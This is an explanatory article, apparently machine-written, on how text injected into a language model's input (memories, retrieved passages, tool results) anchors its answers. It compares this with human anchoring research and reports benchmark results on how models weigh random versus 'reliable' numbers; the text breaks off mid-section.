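# How injected context anchors language model outputs, and how that influence is reduced

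## What injected context is and how it reaches a model's answer

Injected context is text that a software system adds to a language model's input alongside the user's question, such as a fact saved from an earlier conversation, a passage from a document store, profile notes, or search results. A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, bases its answer on both what it learned in training and the text in its input. Developers add text to improve the answer, and it often does. But text that is wrong or irrelevant can also shift the answer toward its own content, much as an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates, which psychologists call the anchoring effect. Researchers have adopted the term for models, where an anchor is a piece of information in the input that a later answer moves toward.

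### How a model produces text

A language model computes, for a given stretch of text, what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model produces a raw score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit $u_i$ and divides by the total:

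$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Every token thus gets a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The software picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 200-token answer takes 200 rounds. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer $Y$, given the input context $C$, as the product of these steps:

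$$P(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

$C$ appears in every factor, so a sentence near the top of the input can directly influence every word of the answer. It can also influence later words indirectly, because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow.

Earlier text reaches the current prediction through attention. Nearly all current models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. At each position a transformer computes a query vector $q$, and for that token and each one before it a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the output is a weighted sum of the values, which the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture writes roughly like this ($d$ is the length of the key vectors):

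$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

An attention head is a unit that performs this step, copying or combining information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many heads, and each head learns its own way of matching tokens. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every earlier token gets some weight, however small, and the formula doesn't include a test of whether a token is true or relevant to the question. A model that discounts a stray sentence has learned to do so in training.

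### One sequence for everything

Chat interfaces display a conversation as separate messages. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson from the open-model hosting company Hugging Face, explains that software joins all the messages into a single prompt before the model runs, and that the model does not "remember" the earlier ones. Control tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

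OpenAI (2025) published a full example of such a sequence for its gpt-oss models. It opens with a system message containing the model's name, its knowledge cutoff and the date. The developer message that follows contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and definitions of three functions for looking up locations and weather. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco comes next. The model writes a request to call the weather function and stops. Outside software runs the function, appends the output (sunny, 20 degrees) and sends the whole sequence, including the model's earlier reasoning, back to the model, which continues its reply from there.

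When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models rank the five roles in this format in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The ranking determines which instructions take priority, but not how much a fact in a low-ranked message should affect an answer. The format has no separate role for stored memories, so an application has to put them in one of the five.

Mei and colleagues put the general case in one line:

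$$C = \mathcal{A}(c_{\text{instr}}, c_{\text{know}}, c_{\text{tools}}, c_{\text{mem}}, c_{\text{state}}, c_{\text{query}})$$

The components are instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory from earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The function $\mathcal{A}$ formats and joins them. Of these, injected context is mostly retrieved knowledge, memory and state.

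### Why builders inject text, and by what routes

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without context. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and doesn't change after training stops. It doesn't include last week's news or a particular user's allergies. Context can include information that is minutes old and specific to one user, but the model can no longer use it once the software leaves it out of the next input.

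How a model combines injected context with its prior knowledge depends partly on how much it has learned about the subject. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a prompt stating that Harry hugged Voldemort and asking how friendly the two are. Because the model has seen so much text about their enmity, the hug should affect its answer less than it would if the prompt were about Susie and Alia, about whom the model knows little. In a close study of one model, they found that context swayed answers less for entities that were probably familiar from training.

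Documents reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages that match the question and adds them to the input before the model answers. Mei and colleagues give the usual reasons for using it, which are access to current and specialized knowledge without a larger model.

Builders use a memory system to supply a model with facts about the user. This software extracts facts from past conversations, stores them and injects some of them into later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Users write custom instructions themselves, as profile notes, but memories increasingly form without any effort from the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, describes a background process that builds a picture of the user from many conversations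 without being asked to save anything.

Tool results are the last main route, and the routes overlap. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as individual topics and searches old chats using retrieval-augmented generation, which appears as a tool call. Coding agents, which use tools in a loop, add still more context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, puts a file of notes into the context at the start, loads other files as it works, and replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary.

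An injected fact can influence an answer before the model begins writing it. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to phrase a web search. The search results, which are skewed toward the stored fact, then enter the input as further context. ChatGPT can list the memories and files behind a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some factors.

### Measuring influence with and without the text

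Researchers test what a piece of context did by asking the model the same question twice, once with the text and once without. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows why both runs are needed. Suppose a prompt contains John Doe's address, a user asks for it, and the model prints it. The address could have come from the prompt or from training. If the model still prints it after someone deletes it from the prompt, it came from training.

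The comparison has a simple formula:

$$\text{influence} = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}, \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

A positive value means the text made this answer more likely, a negative value means it made the answer less likely, and zero means it had no effect. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats means the probability doubled. For an answer of several tokens, the values add up as long as both runs are scored on the same wording. Flemings and colleagues take the absolute value because a shift in either direction can reveal private text. For anchoring, the sign matters because it shows whether the answer moved toward the added text or away from it.

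For example, suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a memory system injects the note "The user loves Sydney." Assume that only three answers are possible, each a single token, and that the note raises the logit of "Sydney" by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Answer | Logit without note | Probability without note | Logit with note | Probability with note | Influence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
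| Canberra | 4.0 | 86.7% | 4.0 | 61.5% | −0.34 |
| Sydney | 2.0 | 11.7% | 3.5 | 37.3% | +1.16 |
| Melbourne | 0.0 | 1.6% | 0.0 | 1.1% | −0.34 |

"Canberra" loses a quarter of the total probability even though its logit did not change, because softmax makes the probabilities of all the answers sum to 1. It is still the most likely answer, so a test that records only the top answer would find no effect. But a user whose software samples from these probabilities would now get "Sydney" in about 37 runs out of 100, up from 12. If the note had raised the logit for "Sydney" by 2.5, "Sydney" would have become the most likely answer.

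Du and colleagues measure the whole shift with a context's persuasion score, which is the average influence over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability with the context present. The score cannot be negative, and here it is about 0.22 nats.

The same method works on a single word. Flemings and colleagues ran it on a news story in which Japan's defense minister said that his jets had never encountered a UFO. When LLaMA 3 8B was about to write "UFO", the word "UFO" in the article had the most influence. Words related to Japan also had a strong influence, but "flying" and "object" did not. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which deleting one earlier "and" changed a model's most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". The deletion cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%,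 an influence of about 0.53 nats.

Asking a model what influenced its answer takes less effort than running it again without the text in question, but it is a poor substitute. Jiang and colleagues collected words whose removal changed a model's top prediction, then asked the same model whether removing each word would make a difference. Models from the Qwen family wrongly said no for 31% to 80% of these words, depending on the model and the benchmark, and Gemma models did so for 11% to 46%.

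Deleting text in the second run also shifts the position of everything after it, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so part of a measured difference may come from the deletion itself rather than the meaning of the deleted text. This concern is greatest for small effects. Researchers also cannot see the full probabilities of many commercial models, so they usually compare the answers instead. They ask a set of questions with and without the added text and count how many answers change.

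### When the pull is a fault

Whether a model responded well to injected context depends on whether the text is relevant and true, relevant and false, or irrelevant. The size and direction of the context's influence on the answer aren't enough to judge this.

Builders hope that injected context will be relevant and true. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With the user's camera, housing and lights in its context, it names a trigger that fits. Context should have a large influence in a case like this. True memories can also correct errors. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and injected memories from chats in which the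 user held the correct view. The model switched to the right answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of science questions. Those rates probably rest on few questions, since current models get most of this test right without help, but an effect of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

Relevant but false context works through the same mechanism. In an example from OpenAI's post, a user back home in California asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT, with an old note that the user is in Singapore, recommends places open there at 5:19 in the morning. The note was true when the system saved it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, in front of each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.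 Claude often had no correct answer to displace, since it got only 52% of the questions right without added context. But it followed the false sentence almost as often, 98.7% of the time, on the most popular subjects. Whether that counts as a fault depends partly on the task. A model told to answer only from a document should report what the document states, including its errors.

Irrelevant context can change a model's answer, although it should have no influence, whether it is true or not. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) asked a model for the original language of the film *A Hunting Accident*, and the model answered English. When the sentence "Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera" came before the same question, the model answered Italian. Ponchielli was an Italian composer with no connection to the film. Jeripity Venkata also cites a 2024 finding that the mere presence of a passage, relevant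 or not, displaced answers that models otherwise got right in over 60% of cases.

Du and colleagues found that contexts shift a model's answers more when they mention the subject of the question. This held for at least 83% of the question types they tested, at every model size. They used Pythia models of at most 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the result is better evidence that these contexts have more influence than of how much more they have.

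Whether a note is true and relevant can depend on when the user asks and what they ask. "The user is in Singapore" is relevant and true on the night of the trip, false a week later, and irrelevant at any time to a question about Australia's capital. A system therefore has to judge each note against each question. Stripping out all context would remove the camera advice along with the Singapore restaurants. Anthropic advises builders to find the smallest set of useful tokens, but adds that minimal does not necessarily mean short. The aim is to use context selectively, so a fair test of any remedy has to count the good answers it loses as well as the bad ones it prevents.

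## The anchoring effect in human judgment

The best-known demonstration of the anchoring effect used a wheel of fortune to set the anchor. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. They spun the wheel in front of each group, asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in a group that got 10 and 45% in a group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

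People can also produce the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, and the descending order gives a larger partial result.

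### The anchoring index

The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect as a fraction of the gap between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate}_{\text{high}} - \text{median estimate}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

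Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) introduced the index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities with no anchor, then set the low anchor for each question at the 15th percentile of those answers and the high anchor at the 85th. New participants judged whether the true value was above or below one of the two anchors before giving their own estimate. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the anchors for the number of UN members were 14 and 127, so an index of 0.5 would put the two median estimates about 56 countries apart. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people, which puts the wheel-of-fortune result slightly below that range.

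The index depends on the choice of anchors. People who first consider whether Gandhi lived to 140 give higher estimates of his age, even though 140 is absurd. An anchor of 1,000 would make the denominator, the distance between the anchors, several times larger but could hardly move the estimates in proportion, so the index would fall. *Anchoring in Payment* gives a related reason to set anchors by percentile. In its 16 field studies of 21,997 customers who could pay what they wanted, the distance between two anchors in percentiles of what people paid predicted anchoring much better than the distance in money. Two indices are therefore comparable only if their anchors sit at similar points in the range of unanchored answers.

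### Comparing a number and merely seeing it

In both the wheel of fortune study and Jacowitz and Kahneman's design, people compare the anchor with a quantity and then estimate that quantity. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a number could influence an estimate without that comparison. They had 116 students draw a slip of paper from a bag, and the number on it was always 1,930. Some students compared it with the number of countries in the UN, others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159 at the time. Among students who knew little about the subject, the anchor raised estimates in both groups.

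A second experiment, with 549 students, varied how closely people looked at the number. Students got an "identification number" near 1,930 and later estimated how many physicians the phone book listed. Those who only noted the color of the ink showed a small effect (a correlation of 0.16). The effect was moderate (0.29) for those who checked whether the number was greater than 1,920 or 1,940, and large (0.48) for those who compared it directly with the number of physicians. Of the students who got a number, 79% said it had no effect on their answer, but these students estimated 322 physicians on average, compared with 221 in the group without a number.

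The two-step effect has replicated well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gathered 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people from 96 studies. Anchoring effects did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with and without preregistration, a research plan filed before data collection. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues asked 368 people three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's original questions, and all three produced clear anchoring. The effect is weaker for prices. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods and found a moderate effect, smaller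 than in the early experiments.

The evidence that merely seeing a number anchors judgment is much weaker. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or null effects when people see a number but do not compare it with anything. Röseler, Weber and colleagues list two failed replications, and Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* is equally negative, noting that a meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Wilson and colleagues' own results were also mixed. In their third study, copying out 35 numbers shifted a later estimate, but copying out seven did not.

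The meta-analysis also found reduced or null effects for random numbers. The wheel of fortune experiment, the most famous study of anchoring, is not typical because it combined a random number with an explicit comparison. Anchors that seem informative, such as the asking price of a house, are more likely to influence judgment.

### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and move away from it but stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described the process as a loop in which a person tests whether the current number is plausible, shifts it if it isn't, and stops at the first number that passes. To estimate the freezing point of vodka, for example, someone might start from 0°C, where water freezes. If they find anything between −20°C and −40°C plausible, they will stop near −20°C, the end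 of that range closest to where they started.

The adjustment account has trouble explaining why plausible anchors affect judgments. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite a study that anchored valuations of a house listed at $74,900 on prices from $65,900 to $83,900. All the anchors were believable, so nobody had a reason to adjust, but the valuations still followed them.

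The account also implies that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time pressure (a correlation of 0.02). Not all four were strong tests. One produced no anchoring, another produced only mixed evidence of it, and in a third the people with a time limit did not report feeling more rushed. The fourth is more convincing because the limit cut average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, and anchoring still did not change significantly. The researchers reject the current version of the model but still favor some form of adjustment, perhaps one in which people overshoot and then move back.

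Strack and Mussweiler instead proposed selective accessibility as the explanation for anchoring. Suppose someone is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. They consider whether the price could be 40,000 and, in doing so, recall facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those facts are still easy to recall when they have to name a figure, so their estimate comes out high. On this view, the anchor affects the estimate mainly through the facts it brings to mind.

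To separate the two explanations, Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 meters, and then asked for its height or its width. They did the same with Cologne Cathedral. If the number alone caused anchoring, it should influence both answers. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by 0.24 when the dimension changed. However, the study had only 32 participants across four conditions. Later tests by other groups failed, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues now consider the model falsified.

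Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that anchoring can be a rational use of limited effort. Each step away from the anchor improves the estimate but takes time, so a sensible person stops when the next improvement is too small to justify the time. Suppose an anchor is 40 units too high, each step halves the remaining error, and a step is worth taking only if it removes more than 4 units. The first three steps remove 20, 10 and 5 units. The fourth would remove only 2.5, so the person stops with an error of 5. If accuracy were worth twice as much, the threshold would fall to 2 units and the fourth step would be worth taking. Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on anchors when time was more valuable, though Röseler, Incerti and colleagues object that the task differed too much from the usual anchoring tasks to be sure it measured anchoring.

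The three accounts have different implications for rewards, knowledge and warnings:

| | Insufficient adjustment | Selective accessibility | Rational use of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | Less anchoring, since people keep adjusting | Little change | Less anchoring, if the reward is large enough |
| Knowledge of the subject | Less anchoring, since fewer values seem plausible | None if the person knows the answer | Less anchoring, since a good estimate takes less effort |
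| Warning about anchors | Less anchoring, if it prompts more adjustment | Little change, unless it brings contrary facts to mind | Less anchoring, if more thought now seems worthwhile |

Rewards for accuracy have done little to reduce anchoring. Wilson and colleagues offered a dinner for two for the most accurate answer, and anchoring was as strong as it was without the prize. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that incentives had little or no effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with weaker anchoring, but it compares studies that also differ in other ways, so the preregistered experiment is better evidence. The weak effect of rewards favors selective accessibility, although a chance at a free dinner may be too small a reward to make people think much harder.

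Knowledge reduces anchoring, which all three accounts can explain. In Wilson and colleagues' first study, the number had no effect on students who knew the subject well, and in the metastudy, people who rated their knowledge higher tended to show less anchoring. But experts who don't know the answer can still be anchored. Real estate agents who inspected a house and had all the usual information still gave valuations more than $7,000 apart, almost 10% of its value, depending on the listing price they saw.

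Warnings mostly fail to protect people from anchoring. Wilson and colleagues gave 408 students an anchor, no anchor, or an anchor with one of several warnings. Students without an anchor estimated 219 physicians on average. Students who learned in advance that a large number would push their estimates up still averaged around 500. One group, whose first estimates averaged 745, then got the warning and a chance to revise. They lowered their answers, but not by enough. Wilson and colleagues argue that people who cannot notice an anchor's influence don't know how much to correct for it.

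The overall pattern in the metastudy fits adjustment better than selective accessibility. It also fits a newer account in which uncertainty magnifies any bias the anchor creates. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments in which anchoring grew as quantities became larger and therefore harder to judge precisely. None of these theories is generally accepted.

### Considering the opposite

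The best-known remedy is to ask people for reasons why the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years of experience. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each workplace and asked whether a dent was still worth fixing. He told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks for a sale to a dealer and 4,500 for a purchase from one. Half of the participants had to list arguments against the experimenter's figure before giving their own.

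The anchor influenced the experts' estimates, and listing counterarguments reduced its influence. A second study, done in a laboratory, found that the anchor and the counterarguments had additive effects. This suggests that the counterarguments offset the anchor's effect on the estimate without preventing it.

Listing reasons against an anchor removed its effect in an experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also describe. Participants compared the last two digits of their social security number with the probability that a Republican would win the next presidential election, and then estimated that probability. People who first listed reasons that fit the anchor, or no reasons, showed a significant anchoring effect, but people who listed reasons against it showed none. Politeness can't easily explain this result, because there was no customer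 to contradict. It could be a factor with mechanics, who may hesitate to contradict a potential customer until a request for counterarguments gives them permission.

The remedy came from the selective accessibility model, but it doesn't require the model to be right. Contrary arguments could just as well work by prompting people to adjust further from the anchor, and debiasing also reduced anchoring in the metastudy, which questions the model. However, the car experts had to argue against one particular price, so the experiment didn't test whether general advice to consider the opposite would help people who don't know which number is influencing them.

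### What the comparison with models can show

Huang and colleagues put the two-step questions to a language model, take the median answers after high and low anchors, and compute the same index. They note that comparing the model with humans does not assume that both use the same cognitive process. The scores also need to be compared with care, because a human index usually compares groups of different people, while Huang and colleagues ask one model the same question 100 times per anchor. They also take the absolute value of the index, so a model whose answers move away from the anchors still gets a positive score.

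People and models can have similar anchoring indexes for different reasons. Psychologists have measured anchoring in people for fifty years and still disagree about what produces it, because several mechanisms lead to much the same estimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) says that human biases probably enter models through training on human text and feedback. A model could then reproduce the pattern of anchored answers without adjusting from a starting point or weighing whether more thought is worth the effort. A model might also give a number a higher score merely because it appeared earlier in the input.

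Distinguishing the possible causes of anchoring takes measurements inside the network or experiments in which each cause predicts a different answer, as Strack and Mussweiler tried to do with height and width. The same caution applies to remedies. Listing counterarguments might not help a model at all, or it might help by adding text that favors other answers, which is not a reason psychologists have proposed for people.

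## How numbers in a prompt shift model estimates

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a benchmark that adapts the two main designs from human anchoring studies to language models. Of its 100 questions, 60 follow the two-step procedure. In one, the model estimates how many billion cubic meters of water commercial avocado growing uses each year. The true value is 6.9, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85. In the other 40 questions, the model sees a number unrelated to the quantity. For example, a line saying that a drawer holds 939 socks comes before a question about how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest. The answer is about 390.

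The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators kept those whose answers models were unlikely to have learned. If models, like people, are more easily anchored on unfamiliar subjects, this selection makes anchoring look more common than it is in everyday use.

### How SynAnchors counts an anchored question

Huang and colleagues collected up to 100 answers per question and condition and discarded the highest and lowest 15%. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the answers after the high and low anchors differed significantly (p < 0.05) and the anchoring index was above 0.4, the bottom of the usual human range.

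The irrelevant-number questions have no high and low versions to compare. For these, Huang and colleagues pair answers given with the number ($v_{\text{anchor}}$) and without it ($v_{\text{orig}}$) and compute a relative error:

$$\text{R-Error} = \text{mean}\left(\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{orig}}}{v_{\text{orig}}}\right|\right)$$

A question counts as anchored if the difference is significant and the relative error is above 0.2.

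Like Huang and colleagues' version of the anchoring index, the relative error counts shifts away from the number as well as toward it. Random variation also inflates this error. Suppose a model answers 300 half the time and 500 half the time, whether or not it sees the number. Pairing those answers at random gives an average relative error of about 0.27, which is over the threshold. The significance test should screen out most such cases, but a small real shift in a model whose answers vary widely can pass both tests.

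The share of anchored questions ranged from 60.5% for the smallest of the 11 models to 22% for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Average index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
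| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The figure for the smallest model is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues left out questions with fewer than 30 usable answers, and the percentages imply that only 38 of the 100 questions remained for this model, including just two two-step questions. The high rate for irrelevant numbers may reflect unstable answers as much as anchoring. The results for larger models are more reliable. As in humans, comparing a quantity with a number has a much stronger effect than merely seeing the number. Qwen3 was anchored on 22 questions, 20 of which were two-step.

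Most of the average indexes fall in or near the human range, but the size of the shift in models can only be compared loosely with the shift in people. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured a median shift of 7.17 percentage points in six small models, including GPT-2, compared with 20 points for people in the wheel of fortune experiment. The paper warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure pools several.

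All the models in SynAnchors date from 2024 and 2025. The two reasoning models had the lowest anchoring rates, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning weakens anchoring. But these two are also very large, so size could explain the result. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), however, tested seven models for several human biases and found that varying how much the models deliberated did not change anchoring. Anchoring was also the only bias that ran in the human direction in every model.

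### Random numbers and reliable sources

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested much newer models and varied the stated source of the number. The main test had 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Each model saw the same anchors with two different descriptions. In one version, the anchors were described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and the model had to say whether the true value was higher or lower. In the other, they were described as coming from a "reliable reference source".

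Jhang computes the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale, question by question:

$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so an estimate of twice the true value counts as just as far off as an estimate of half. This suits quantities that range from single digits to billions. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, a ratio of 2.25. If a model estimates 120 after the high anchor and 80 after the low one, the ratio of its estimates is 1.5, and the index is ln(1.5) / ln(2.25), or 0.5.

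Source selectivity is the index for the reliable source minus the index for the random number. It is high when a model shifts its estimates toward numbers that seem informative and ignores the rest. A model that ignores every number or follows every number equally scores 0.

The table shows the results when models gave a single estimate, with 95% intervals in brackets. The "already known" column comes from a pilot test in which each model made 20 estimates without an anchor.

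| Model | Already known | Index, random number | Index, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol (OpenAI) | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort (Google) | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort (Google) | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
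| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

Random numbers had little or no effect on the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An index of 0.04 means that estimates after the high anchor were about 3% above those after the low one. The wheel of fortune gave an index of 0.36 in people.

The same numbers had a large effect on two of these models when the prompt presented them as coming from a reliable source. Estimates were about 49% higher after the high anchor than after the low one for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 42% higher for gpt-6.1-sol. Source selectivity was 0.47 and 0.46 for these models, 0.18 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort, and about zero for Gemini at high effort. The difference between the two Gemini settings suggests that more reasoning can weaken the effect of a number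 that seems informative, even though the pilot found no gain in knowledge at the higher setting. However, Jhang ran some of the high-effort calls on a different schedule and did not plan a formal test of the difference.

The results for the two open-weight models are too uncertain to use. Each question's index is calculated from only one answer per anchor, so if one answer is off by a factor of ten, the index changes by 2.8.

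The commercial models' indexes for random numbers are near zero partly because these models could already answer the questions, so the indexes don't show how much random numbers would shift their estimates on questions they can't answer. For this reason, Jhang treats the anchoring results for gpt-6.1-sol and both Gemini settings as descriptive and formally tests only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Neither test found a significant effect of random numbers.

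The closest predecessor to Jhang's work is AnchorBench, which Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. As Jhang describes it, AnchorBench separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and inserts them into the prompt in several ways. A benchmark that mixes the two can't show whether a model is swayed by irrelevant anchors or is making good use of evidence.

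### When a shift is reasonable

Moving toward a number is a fault only if the number gets more weight than it deserves. Statistics offers a yardstick for this. Suppose a model's own estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{own}}$, and the number in the prompt is a separate estimate of the same quantity with an error variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{num}}$. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average of the two gives the number this weight:

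$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{own}} + \sigma^2_{\text{num}}}$$

If the number rises by one unit, the combined estimate rises by $w$ units, so the weight is also the anchoring index that a well-calibrated model would have. The weight is 0 for a random number, which contains no information about the quantity, and 0.5 for a source exactly as reliable as the model. It is also 0 when the model can answer the question with certainty, however good the source.

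By this standard, the new commercial models respond to random numbers about as they should. Their index of 0.43 or 0.49 for the reliable source is harder to defend. It would be reasonable if the model and the source were about equally reliable on every question, but gpt-6.1-sol already knew 80% of the answers in the pilot. If it had ignored the source on those questions and copied the source's number on the other 20%, its average index would have been 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models are well above these limits, so if the main questions were about as familiar as the pilot ones, the models must have shifted on some questions they could have answered correctly on their own. Each of those shifts made the answer worse, because every number from the "reliable" source was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

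A prompt can also suggest that a number is informative without naming a source. One SynAnchors question asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asks how many it has. Someone who brings up 2,500 presumably has a reason, so a model that doesn't know the answer might sensibly move toward it. This kind of inference probably explains some of the anchoring on two-step questions. Jhang's results support this reading, since the random-number prompts included the same comparison but had almost no effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Jhang's models were also newer and knew more of the answers.

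The sock questions don't have this ambiguity, because the number of socks in a drawer is irrelevant to the number of trees in the Amazon. Any consistent shift in estimates toward the sock number is therefore bias. Likewise, a user's stored laptop budget should not affect a model's estimate of what a roof repair costs.

### Confidence matters more than accuracy

Under the yardstick, a number gets less weight when the model's own estimate is more reliable. But the only signal of reliability available to a model is how strongly it favors an answer, and it can strongly favor a wrong one. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested whether confidence or accuracy protects against irrelevant numbers.

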